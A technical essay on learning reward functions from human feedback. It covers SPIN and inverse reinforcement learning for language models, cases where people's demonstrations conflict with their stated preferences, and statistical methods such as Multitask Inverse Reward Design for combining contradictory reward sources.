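The algorithm in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) alternates between two steps. First, it trains a reward model to score human-written answers above the current language model's samples. Then it trains the language model on that reward with reinforcement learning, and the updated model generates the samples for the next round. Adversarial imitation is similar and uses a classifier trained to distinguish human-written answers from the model's samples. TextGAIL applied this approach to text in 2021.

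SPIN follows from the same equations if the language model no longer has to be optimal for some reward function. This saves memory and computation but leaves the model less constrained. Zeng and colleagues give an example for DPO with three possible answers, of which the initial model gives only the first two. If the first wins the comparison, DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer's probability falls to zero. The loss doesn't determine where that probability goes, so most of it could go to the third answer, which nobody has judged. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty prevents this, because the penalty becomes infinite if the model gives any probability to an answer that the initial model never gives.

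Zeng and colleagues compared SPIN with inverse reinforcement learning on MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10:

| Method | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 6.16 | 3.29 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 6.33 | 6.60 |

The starting model scored 5.37, so the second round of SPIN left it much worse than it started. Chen and colleagues had reported a rise from 5.94 to 6.78 on the same benchmark. They started from a different fine-tuned model and, after the first round, mixed in samples from the previous round, which may have made training more stable. Shaikh and colleagues' result with a changing reference model also suggests that SPIN can be fragile, although they trained on only a few examples.

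Zeng and colleagues expect a separate reward model to generalise better because it can score new answers during reinforcement learning. They also cite a 2024 study in which inverse reinforcement learning kept a model's answers diverse while improving its performance, even without new samples.

### When the written answer is worse

Suppose people answer a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time, and the model already manages 90%. Wrong answers are three times as common among the human-written answers as among the model's, so SPIN's best scoring function scores wrong answers 1.10 and correct ones −0.25. At λ = 1, one round of training would lower the model's accuracy to 70%.

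Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits how good the model can get, and they suggest looking for a target that changes during training. In 2024, a small model could learn a lot from almost any careful writer, but a model today may write better code than the person whose program training treats as the better answer.

DITTO comes with a theorem about beating the demonstrator. If α is the weight of the KL penalty, the trained model earns more reward than the demonstrator when

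J* − demonstrator's reward > α × (KL from the best model − KL from the reference model),

where J* is the highest achievable value of the reward minus the penalty. Roughly, the demonstrator has to leave room for improvement, and training has to get close enough to the best model. However, nobody can check this without knowing the true reward. DITTO also assumes that the demonstrator's text earns the highest possible average reward, and under that assumption the condition can never hold.

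Even if the human-written answers are better, the reward model may learn to reward some other difference, such as length. Suppose people and the model are equally accurate, but 90% of the human-written answers are short, compared with 30% of the model's samples. If length and accuracy are unrelated, the best scoring function gives every short answer 1.10 and every long one −1.95, so a short wrong answer beats a long correct one. This does little harm if the developers keep collecting new samples, because the difference in scores disappears once the model's answers are short as often as people's are. If they freeze the reward model after one round, reinforcement learning could go on making answers shorter.

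Developers can choose the written answers more carefully. UltraChat200k is a selection of about 200,000 dialogues from 1.4 million, and for one experiment Li and colleagues kept only the 10,000 best answers. A filter could also remove any pair in which the model's sample is better than the written answer, but someone or something would then have to judge the pairs, which these methods were meant to avoid. Hiring expert writers raises the limit that the written answers place on the model's quality, but doesn't remove it.

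For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so developers don't need to assume that the human-written solution is better. Zeng and colleagues describe how the company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 this way. A version trained only on such checks solved problems well but mixed languages in its answers, so DeepSeek added later stages of fine-tuning and preference learning to improve the writing.

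Treating human-written text as better than model output is much safer when the goal is to write like a particular person. Imitating style is then the whole purpose, though it would be a fault if the developer wanted correct answers. GPT-4 is far more capable than the model Shaikh and colleagues trained with DITTO, but its emails lost most of their comparisons when it had no examples to follow. It also relied more on stock phrases, such as hoping that a message finds the reader well.

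The participants could also start from a GPT-4 draft, and they often changed nearly half of it. Someone who rewrites a draft they could have kept presumably prefers the new version. This is good evidence for ranking the finished email above that draft, but not above everything a model might write later.

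## When people demonstrate one thing and say they prefer another

When the delivery robot's customer walked route B once and then said that route C was better, the robot could attribute the mismatch to noise. A customer with w = 4 and β = 1 would do this about one time in five. But if the customer walks B on 90 days out of 100 and says that C is better in 90 out of 100 separate comparisons, no amount of noise around a single value of w would produce both majorities, because C is better than B only when w is above 3.

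This is a systematic conflict, meaning a disagreement between feedback types that more data doesn't remove. A learner that multiplies the likelihoods would settle on a w of about 3, which implies that the customer hardly cares whether the robot takes B or C, and the learner would become more certain of this with every new walk and comparison. But that value predicts that the customer would choose B and C about equally often, while the customer was 90% consistent both in walking and in answering. A learner can detect the conflict by checking whether a separate value of w for each feedback type fits the data much better than one shared value.

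### Six causes of the same conflict

Detecting a conflict doesn't explain it. At least six different customers could walk B and say C:

| Cause | Why the customer walks B but says C | Test that should remove the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Limited skill | They keep getting lost on route C | Let them pick a route on a map and have the robot drive it |
| Weakness of will | They mean to spare the rug, but give in to impatience at the door | Have them commit to a route the evening before |
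| Wanting to look good | The rug's owner is listening when they answer | Ask them in private |
| Judging without bearing the effort | Walking C is tiring, but saying "C" isn't | Have them walk whichever route they choose |
| Answering a different question | They take "better" to mean "better for the rug" | Ask which route they want for their own parcel, waiting time included |
| A change of mind | After the walks, they found out what cleaning the rug costs | Ask them to walk again |

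The robot should take route C for the customer who gets lost and route B for the one who was being polite. Effort is harder to deal with. If the robot will do the walking, the customer's tiredness no longer matters, so the customer's answer is a better guide than the demonstration, as long as the customer has thought about the extra three minutes of waiting.

The tests can mislead too. Someone who commits to route C the evening before may be guarding against impatience the next day, or may just not be tired yet. An answer can also describe how the person thinks a machine should behave rather than what they would enjoy. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which annotators changed their answers when they believed the answers would influence a learning system, and some overrode their own judgment to teach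 the system a norm.

### How people drive and how they want to be driven

Developers of self-driving cars have often assumed that an aggressive driver wants an aggressive car. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile route with 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway. On a later date, they rode as passengers while a simulated autonomous car repeated some of the tasks in four styles: the student's own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another student's.

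The researchers didn't tell the students that one of the styles was their own. They also changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed out jerks caused by the simulator's steering, because some people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving. The students rated how much they would want each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own. The researchers scored each style's defensiveness from measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

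On average, students preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012), but the difference was significant on only two of the four test tasks. On a task that involved changing lanes behind a slowing car and merging back, students chose, on average, a more aggressive style than their own.

On each task, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the driving style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own style. One student said of their own driving that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". The defensiveness of the style participants preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs, which correlated at only 0.40 with that of their actual style.

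If asked, these students would therefore have sincerely said they wanted a car that drives like them, and a car built on that answer would have been wrong for them. But their demonstrations may still have been accurate. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people prefer lower speeds when they aren't in control. A person may be content to brake late when driving but hate it when a machine does the same. In that case both kinds of feedback are accurate, but they concern different situations, and only the ratings the person gives as a passenger apply to riding in a self-driving car.

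The evidence is thin for an idea that could apply so widely. The simulator didn't move, which may have affected how fast the car seemed to be going, and the students could choose among only four styles. The statistical test treated about 60 choices as independent although they came from 15 people, so it probably overstates the certainty. Nine of the 15 preferred another style to their own on at least one task, but someone picking at random among four styles would almost certainly do that too.

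In *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Sajednia, Akash and colleagues also used a simulator, with cars that drive themselves while a person supervises. They describe the preferred style as depending on the situation and on how much the person trusts the car. This fits the differences between tasks that Basu and colleagues found, but the study did not repeat their comparison between driving and being driven.

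### What skilled writers write and what they choose

Writing allows a similar test, because good writers can also judge writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers, mostly from leading US creative writing programmes, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Language models did the same task. The writers then judged pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which, and never judged their own work. Another 516 college-educated readers also judged pairs.

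When the models had only instructions and examples in the prompt, the writers strongly preferred the human passages. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, for 30 of the authors, and the result reversed. These are the estimated chances that a reader chose the fine-tuned model's passage:

| Judges | Better writing | Closer to the author's style |
|---|---|---|
| The 28 writers | 58% | 74% |
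| Other readers | 70% | 80% |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes an experiment with the same design and number of writers, and 131 other readers. The writers preferred human text in 82.7% of cases when the models were prompted, but preferred AI text in 62% of cases after the models were fine-tuned. The two papers may well share data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

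Judges with the same training as the writers preferred the human-written text in most pairs with prompted models, but preferred the AI text in most pairs with fine-tuned ones. By their judgment, a learner that ranks human-written text above model output would have been wrong about most of the fine-tuned pairs. It would have been even less reliable at predicting the preferences of ordinary readers, who preferred the AI's writing quality even before fine-tuning. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds a similar split in earlier research. AI text did better in the two studies it lists with average readers as judges, and professional writers did better in the two with literary experts.

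Limited skill is the most likely cause here. The writers were imitating another author's voice, and the model had trained on everything that author had published. Their passages show how well they could imitate that voice rather than how well they wanted to. The experiments also compare what the group wrote with what the group chose, so they can't show that any individual writer's preferences conflicted with their own writing.

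The writers' later reactions are harder to interpret. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them and told them that AI had written passages they had preferred. Many lost confidence in their own taste, and some came to see the point of writing as process and intention rather than the quality of the text. These writers may have changed their minds, or they may have already cared about more than the words on the page, which were all the blind comparison covered. A reward model trained on the blind comparisons would not reflect anything they valued beyond the text.

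### Why behaviour can't separate goals from errors

Perhaps a learner could work out the cause by watching the person for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it can't, even with unlimited observation. Their argument goes like this:

1. Behaviour comes from a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into actions, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes.
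2. Suppose the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. Watching them further then can't teach it anything.
3. Every possible reward function still fits, because for each one there is a planner that would turn it into exactly this behaviour.
4. The learner might therefore look for the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.
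5. Some absurd explanations are almost that short. One is that the person wants nothing and simply acts this way. Another is that they want to perform exactly the actions they perform, each for its own sake.
6. Reversing the signs of both parts gives an explanation that fits equally well and is about as simple. If a person could be wanting money and pursuing it competently, they could also be wanting to lose money and failing at every turn.
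7. The explanation that people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify a great many biases and how strong each of them is.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove steps 3 to 6, assuming the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Step 7 is a conjecture, which they support with examples such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay. A reasonable explanation of anchoring would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument is damaging even without step 7, because step 6 leaves the learner unable to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

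The noisy-choice model has the same symmetry, since reversing the signs of β and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The delivery robot can rule out the reversed rewards only by assuming that β is positive, meaning that the customer is at least trying to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. It can't come from the data, and they think people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong.

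In one of their examples, a poker player, Alice, holds a full house. Her opponent Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting as if he had them. Alice stays in the hand. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, believe he has the cards and want to flatter him by losing. Her action fits either motive. If Alice were a program, her code might reveal the motive, provided its variables meant what their names suggest, but nobody knows how to read a person's brain like that.

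### Does asking people supply the missing assumption?

Asking Alice what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because answering is also behaviour, and the argument already covers behaviour in every situation, including interviews. If Alice wanted to flatter Bob, she would have good reason to say that she was playing for money. Similarly, the customer who walks B and says C might want C and get lost, or might want B and be speaking politely. Both explanations predict all the same walks and answers.

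The robot can learn from stated preferences only if it assumes something about how people answer. If it assumes that the customer's answers are honest and well informed, it can take the goal from the answers and use the walks to learn what mistakes the customer makes. It might then learn that the customer gets lost near the stairs, and allow for this in later demonstrations. This replaces the assumption that people mostly do what is best for them with the assumption that they mostly say what they want.

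That can still be worth doing, since the second assumption is sometimes much safer than the first. A learner driver, for example, knows that they didn't mean to stall the car. But people's reports about themselves aren't stable enough to settle every case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values, so an algorithm that relies on people's answers also needs a way to choose among them.

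### When the learner's model creates the conflict

Sometimes the person is consistent, and the learner sees a conflict because it has misread the comparisons. Most methods assume that people compare clips by adding up the rewards in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare them by regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour. When nothing depends on chance,

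regret = value at the start − (reward during the clip + value at the end),

where the value of a state is the best total reward still attainable from it.

One example has two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward, so the clip of the car that is about to crash has the higher total reward.

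The same thing can happen to the delivery robot. Suppose the customer has w = 2 and compares two one-minute clips. In one, the robot is already on the rug and crosses one more tile to get off, which is its best option. In the other, it is on bare floor and drives away from the customer, so it will need another minute to get back.

| Clip | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the rug | −3 | 0 |
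| Driving away from the customer | −1 | 2 |

At β = 1, a customer who judges by regret prefers the first clip 88% of the time. If they judged by summed reward, the figure would be 12%. A robot that assumes summed reward can explain the 88% only with w = −2, which means that the customer likes wheel marks. But the customer's demonstrations of route B imply that w is between 1 and 3, so the robot would find that the demonstrations and the stated preference contradict each other. If it assumed regret instead, w = 2 would explain both.

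To test which model fits real people better, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rules of a simple delivery game, including what each coin, roadblock and collision was worth, and collected 1,812 comparisons of short clips. The average loss was 0.57 under the regret model, 0.62 under the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing, which means they typically gave the person's real answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. The gap between the models is small, but it affected learning. With few comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. Both models led to near-optimal driving when there were many comparisons, but the summed-reward model did so only because the researchers had collected extra comparisons chosen to help it, and without them it did worse than driving at random.

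Misreading regret as reward doesn't always do harm. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that a learner making this mistake estimates how much worse each action is than the best one available. If those estimates are exact, they form a reward function that differs from the true reward only by potential-based shaping, so demonstrations wouldn't contradict it. The delivery robot had trouble because its reward function could only account for minutes and tiles. Estimation errors can also do harm, especially if they give a net reward for going in circles.

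When nothing depends on chance, comparing complete trajectories avoids the problem. If both trajectories start in the same place and run to the end of the task, the two models make identical predictions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories for this reason, although this makes it harder for the learner to tell which step made the difference.

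The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that the person knows or can estimate how good each action is compared with the best alternative (*SP3O*, 2026). A customer who has never seen the building can't tell whether the robot is driving away from them or taking a shortcut.

People can also switch between judging by summed reward and judging by regret. Someone who never buys lottery tickets will still say that winning is better than losing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether the wording of the question affects how people judge, with nine people per wording. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward, compared with asking which path people preferred. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference, perhaps because the sample was small or because answers to the neutral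 question were already close to regret. The researchers suggest asking both kinds of question, since answers about outcomes can show that winning is good and answers about decisions can show that buying the ticket is a mistake.

For language models, the distinction matters mainly when people judge part of a conversation or a chain of reasoning, because a complete answer to a single prompt has no later steps to anticipate. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that someone who judges half a solution imagines how it will continue, and may reverse their preference if they imagine a worse continuation. Their training method, which treats comparisons as based on regret, improved results on mathematical reasoning and on datasets of human preferences.

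### Whether to trust actions or judgments

The case for trusting actions is that people give something up when they act. The customer who walks B every morning gives something up each time to save three minutes, but gave up nothing by saying "C". Actions are also less affected by how a question is worded. Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this is often a reasonable approximation, but object that failing to reach a goal doesn't show that the person wanted to fail.

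The case for trusting the stated preference over the demonstration is that a demonstration is limited by the demonstrator's ability. The writers who preferred ChatGPT's imitations could recognise a quality they hadn't produced. Basu and colleagues draw the same conclusion for cars, since people can easily show how they drive but may be unable to show how they want to be driven. This argument is strongest for considered judgments from people who have experienced the result and had time to think about it.

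However, thinking longer doesn't always lead to one stable answer. In a study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, researchers asked people about a well-known puzzle involving gambles and then argued for one of the answers, and some people switched. Their second answer may have been better informed, or they may have been agreeing with the last argument they heard.

On this evidence, the most defensible policy is to trust neither actions nor stated preferences by default, because the right choice depends on why they conflict. Actions deserve more weight when the person could have acted differently and will continue to face the same downsides. Stated preferences deserve more weight when the task is beyond the person's skill, or when the machine will put them in a new position, such as the passenger seat. Before choosing either, a developer should check that the conflict remains when the comparisons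 are modeled differently. Keeping both possibilities open requires more feedback, such as the tests for the customer's six possible motives, and a learner that can represent contradictory rewards.

If no such test is possible, the consequences of each mistake can still help to decide. A car that is too cautious wastes its passenger's time, but the passenger can tell it to hurry up, whereas one that is too aggressive may frighten them or cause a crash before they can say anything.

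## Combining sources that contradict each other

Suppose the delivery robot's customer always walks across the rug, but says they would wait ten minutes to avoid crossing a single tile of it. The robot estimates from the walks that w is 0 and from the answers that w is 10. Both estimates are bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the robot multiplies them, it gets a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.35. This combined estimate is more certain than either original, even though a value of 5 is very unlikely under both.

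This happens because the tails of a bell curve fall quickly. At w = 0 the walks fit perfectly, but the curve for the answers has dropped to exp(−200) of its peak. At w = 5 both curves have dropped to exp(−50), so their product is exp(−100), far larger than exp(−200). Numbers this small should be a warning that the sources conflict, but they disappear when the learner rescales the product to add up to one. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2021) calls the result an "undesirable compromise". *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion of Gaussian Process* (2014) describes each source in a product as having a veto, and warns that one overconfident source can spoil the result.

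The size of the disagreement does not affect the robot's certainty. The product's standard deviation depends only on those of the two curves, so it would also be 0.35 if the curves were centered at w = 4.9 and w = 5.1.

### Alternatives to multiplying

| Method | Average w | Standard deviation | Most likely w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the likelihoods | 5 | 0.35 | 5 |
| Add the two reward functions | 5 | 0 | 5 |
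| Flatten the likelihoods, then multiply | 5 | 1.1 | 5 |
| Mix the two estimates | 5 | 5.0 | 0 and 10 |
| Give both curves heavy tails, then multiply | 5 | 4.8 | 0.1 and 9.9 |

Adding the reward functions gives −2 × minutes − 10 × tiles, which ranks the routes the same way as w = 5 and leaves no uncertainty.

Flattening means raising each likelihood to a power below 1 (0.1 in the table). Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, justify it for data that depart slightly from the model. If the recorded share of heads from a coin could be off by about 2 percentage points, their method counts 10,000 flips as roughly 1,100, and no number of flips counts as more than 1,250. The learner therefore never becomes completely certain. But flattening helps little when sources directly contradict each other. To get a standard deviation of 5, the robot would need a power of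 0.005, which discards 99.5% of the evidence, and the most likely value would still be 5.

Unequal powers work better when we know which source is less reliable. A power of 1 for the walks and 0.01 for the answers moves the centre to 0.1. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) describes a method that learns a power for each source, though not for reward functions.

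A mixture gives each source's estimate a probability of one half, so it keeps both peaks. However, it practically rules out the values in between, including the possibility that the customer exaggerated and really has w = 4. It also gains no precision when the sources agree. Two estimates of 0 would still give a standard deviation of 0.5, whereas multiplying the two distributions would correctly reduce it to 0.35.

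Heavy-tailed curves behave more like a product when the sources agree and more like a mixture when they don't. The table uses Student distributions with four degrees of freedom, whose tails fall much more slowly than a bell curve's. If only one of the curves has heavy tails, the learner's estimate follows the other one. Gagnon deliberately gives only the prior heavy tails, because he assumes that the data are more trustworthy. O'Hagan and Pericchi review fifty years of such results in *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (2012), but note that the results don't yet cover models as complex as those used in practice.

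If the robot has to leave immediately, it takes route C whichever method it uses, because its expected reward depends only on the average w, which is 5 in every row. The methods differ in how much the robot would gain by asking the customer first. Under the product, C is almost certainly the best route, so asking would gain almost nothing. Under the mixture, there is an even chance that the customer doesn't care about the rug, in which case A is 5 points better than C. Asking would therefore raise the expected reward by about 2.5 points, equivalent to two and a half minutes of the customer's time.

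### Cake or avocado toast

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Learning from what she says gives high confidence that she wants toast, while learning from what she does gives high confidence that she wants cake, so at least one of these conclusions is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues look for a set of candidate reward functions broad enough to contain the true one but narrow enough to act on, without trying to work out which conclusion is wrong.

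The method starts with two reward functions that have already been learned, each a weighted sum of known features. The robot can learn more later, but it has to be useful in the meantime. The paper's example is a household robot that should be able to bake a cake without first learning how to paint the walls.

They propose four desiderata for the combined distribution:

- It should include every feature-by-feature combination. If each source has a few wrong weights, the true reward function may take its weight for cake from one source and its weight for toast from the other.
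- It should include every compromise between features, such as all the exchange rates between money and time that lie between the two sources'.
- It should be informative. If both sources would have the robot wash the dishes with soap, it shouldn't need to ask about soap.
- It should be balanced, so that the behaviour each source recommends comes up about equally often.

Their example of a compromise is an assistant that books flights for Alice. She has said that she wants the shortest flight, from which the assistant learns a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. She has usually picked cheap flights before, from which it learns −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. (The prices are obviously not realistic.)

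| Flight | Reward from what she said | Reward from what she did | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −100 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −70 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −80 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −100 |

An assistant that added the rewards would book the $2 flight without asking. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want it to consider all four flights possible and check with Alice. These are the probabilities that each flight is the best one under four ways of combining the weights:

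| Flight | Add | Multiply bell curves | Average in random proportions | Combine feature by feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 0% | 0% | 13% | 25% |
| $2, 5 hours | 100% | 92% | 46% | 50% |
| $6, 2 hours | 0% | 8% | 22% | 0% |
| $9, 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 19% | 25% |

The bell curves here have a standard deviation of 1, as in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tests. Multiplying the curves practically rules out both of the flights that the evidence pointed to. Combining feature by feature keeps those two flights but never picks the $6 flight, because none of the four pairs of weights it produces has an exchange rate that favors that flight.

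Averaging in random proportions can lose something the sources agree on, even though it looks like the best method. Suppose the $1 and $9 flights are refundable and the other two aren't. Each source alone leads to a refundable ticket, although neither gives refunds any weight. Most of the averages lead to a non-refundable one. If refunds matter a great deal to Alice, she would be better off with either source alone.

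### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines behaviour instead of weights. It builds on inverse reward design, which relies on a reward function only in the environment where someone wrote it. MIRD produces each candidate reward function as follows:

1. Draw a random proportion b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories in the environment. For each one, follow the first source's reward function with probability b and the second's otherwise.
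3. Treat the whole set as demonstrations from one person, and find the reward function that best explains them under the noisy-choice model.

Repeating these steps gives the distribution. For instance, if b is 0.25, about a quarter of the simulated trajectories might end in cake and the rest in toast. Step 3 then searches for one reward function that would produce both outcomes in those proportions.

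The method guarantees that following any reward function in the result earns, on average, at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two sources. The proof uses feature counts, such as the average number of cakes a policy makes. The inference in step 3 always finds a reward function whose behaviour has the same average feature counts as the demonstrations, and those are a weighted average of the two sources' counts. Because the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the true reward this behaviour earns is the same weighted average of what the two sources earn. If the cake policy is worth 2 to Alice and the toast policy 6, a candidate inferred from a set with 25% cake demonstrations is worth 5, and no candidate can be worth less than 2. The proof assumes that the robot follows the candidate with the same amount of noise as in the simulation.

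This guarantee is no stronger than the one from picking one source at random and following it, but no method of combining the two sources could guarantee more.

It also holds only in the environment where the simulation ran. If half of the simulated bookings are for the $1 flight and half for the $9 flight, step 3 has to find a reward function that explains why nobody books the other two. No reward function that penalises both dollars and hours fits, because it would always rank the $2 flight above at least one of the booked flights. If price and duration are the only features, step 3 therefore infers that Alice likes spending money and likes long flights. An assistant using this reward function at another airport would look for the slowest, most expensive flight.

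A variant called MIRD-IF (for "independent features") also simulates behaviour under every feature-by-feature combination. This makes the variant more likely to include the true reward function, but the number of combinations doubles with each disputed feature, so twenty disputed features would give more than a million combinations.

### Tests in a simulated kitchen

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods in a small grid-world kitchen. The robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, and it can't undo any of these steps. It avoids actions that would reduce the reward it could still earn, averaged over the candidate reward functions. A good distribution over those functions should therefore make it stop when it needs more information.

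In one test, the first source gave cake a weight of 3 and toast 0, the second did the reverse, and both gave pasta 1. With MIRD, the robot made dough, which it needs for both cake and toast. With MIRD-IF, it did not use the flour, because the true weights might be 0 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta.

Which robot was right depends on how wrong the sources might be. Neither source leads to pasta, so someone who trusts them on that should want the robot to make dough, while someone who suspects errors in individual weights should want it to keep the flour. No method can satisfy both, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues treat this as an unavoidable trade-off between being informative and not ruling out the true reward function.

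A robot may fail to act if the combined estimate leaves too many reward functions possible. In another test, both sources favoured cake, with weights of 1 and about 0.1. The robot made the cake under every method except multiplying bell curves, which gave cake a weight of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71. This left a 22% chance that cake was bad, so the robot didn't risk making it.

The last test varied the relative strength of the two sources' preferences. One source always gave toast a weight of 1, and the other gave cake a weight between 0.01 and 0.7. At 0.01, about 99% of the possible averages of the two reward functions favour toast, so averaging in effect ignores the weaker source. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favour toast just because its weight was larger, since they compare the robot behaviour that each reward function would produce. However, they sometimes made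 the robot do nothing because step 3 had inferred that dough was bad.

These tests are much simpler than a real kitchen. MIRD requires rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and an environment small enough to list every state and predict the result of every action. It combines only two sources. Each candidate requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues say could take too much computation to be practical with neural networks. They also didn't test whether the distribution helps a robot choose which questions to ask. If both sources lead to the same mistake, MIRD will keep it.

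### Detecting a conflict

A broad distribution is wasteful when the sources agree, so a learner should first check whether they do. For bell curves there is a simple test:

distance = (difference between the estimates)² ÷ (sum of their variances).

For the two estimates of w, this is 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200. If both sources were sound, the ratio would average 1 and exceed 3.8 only 5% of the time. In *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing*, Bochardt and Uhlmann (2010) use this test for estimates of an object's position. They stress that someone still has to choose the threshold, because a faulty source can look the same as an unlikely coincidence. When two estimates fail the test, they replace both with a single estimate wide enough to cover whichever is right. For w, the replacement would be centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 5.02.

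Reward functions can have different weights without contradicting each other. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had people write a separate reward function for each environment. A weight of w = 0 works perfectly in a building without a rug and doesn't contradict w = 10 in a building with one. Ratner and colleagues therefore multiply likelihoods that depend on how well each reward function works in its own environment. People took 51.4% less time this way than when they wrote one reward function for all the environments, and the resulting behaviour in new environments had 69.8% less regret.

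Comparing predictions is safer. The learner fits a reward function to one feedback type and checks how well it predicts the other. For the customer who walks B but says C, each 90% of the time, a reward function fitted to the walks might give "C" a 10% chance. Its average loss on the answers would then be 2.08, compared with 0.69 for guessing and about 0.33 for a reward function fitted to other answers. A loss near 0.69 could mean only that the walks contain no information about the question, but a loss of 2.08 means that the reward function gave a high probability to an answer the customer rarely gives.

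A learner can also use β to check whether any of its candidate reward functions explains the feedback. If β is low under all of them, none does. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) infers β together with reward weights of a fixed overall size. In one example, a robot arm's candidate reward functions depended only on efficiency and the distances to a table and a laptop. When a person imperfectly demonstrated keeping a cup near the table, the inferred β was fairly high. A perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from someone's body produced the lowest values, because none of the reward functions included distance from the body.

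The method can miss a conflict if the robot has so many candidate reward functions that one of them fits the feedback by accident. Bobu and colleagues expect that only much more feedback would expose the problem.

Developers training language models often combine rewards for different goals, and these rewards can conflict on individual answers. *GD²PO* (2026) measures the share of answers that score above their group's average on one reward and below it on another. This share stayed high throughout training when the goals were helpfulness and harmlessness.

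*GPDPO* (2026) objects that an answer may or may not count as conflicting depending on which other answers are in the group. Suppose three answers score 9, 8 and 1 for helpfulness and 4, 3 and 8 for harmlessness. All three count as conflicting, and a filter would discard them, although the first beats the second on both scores. If the third answer had scored 1 for harmlessness, neither of the other two would have counted as conflicting. *GPDPO* therefore compares the discarded answers in pairs and learns from any pair in which one answer is better on every reward.

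### What to do about a conflict

Bobu and colleagues suggest three responses to feedback the robot can't explain. A robot carrying something with a person can stop and ask, while one doing a routine job can ignore the correction and continue. A robot can also average over β, which makes it rely more on its prior when the feedback fits worse. Ignoring feedback is the riskiest of these when the person is correcting something the robot has no feature for, since they may have noticed a danger.

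If nobody is available to answer, the robot can choose the option with the best worst case. For Alice's assistant that is the $2 flight, whose lower score is −47, compared with −56 for the $6 flight and −82 for the others. This works only if the two reward functions share a scale. A refundable ticket, if there is one, might be better because the assistant can change it once Alice has replied. Making dough in the kitchen example also left the robot free to decide later.

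Newer methods handle larger problems but don't yet do all of this. MAVRL uses neural networks but still multiplies likelihoods. Baur and colleagues suggest that MAVRL's uncertainty can help show whether the feedback types are consistent. This check is unreliable if multiplying makes the learner more certain even when the sources disagree, as it did with w. MAVRL also represents each reward with a single bell curve, which can't have peaks at both 0 and 10.

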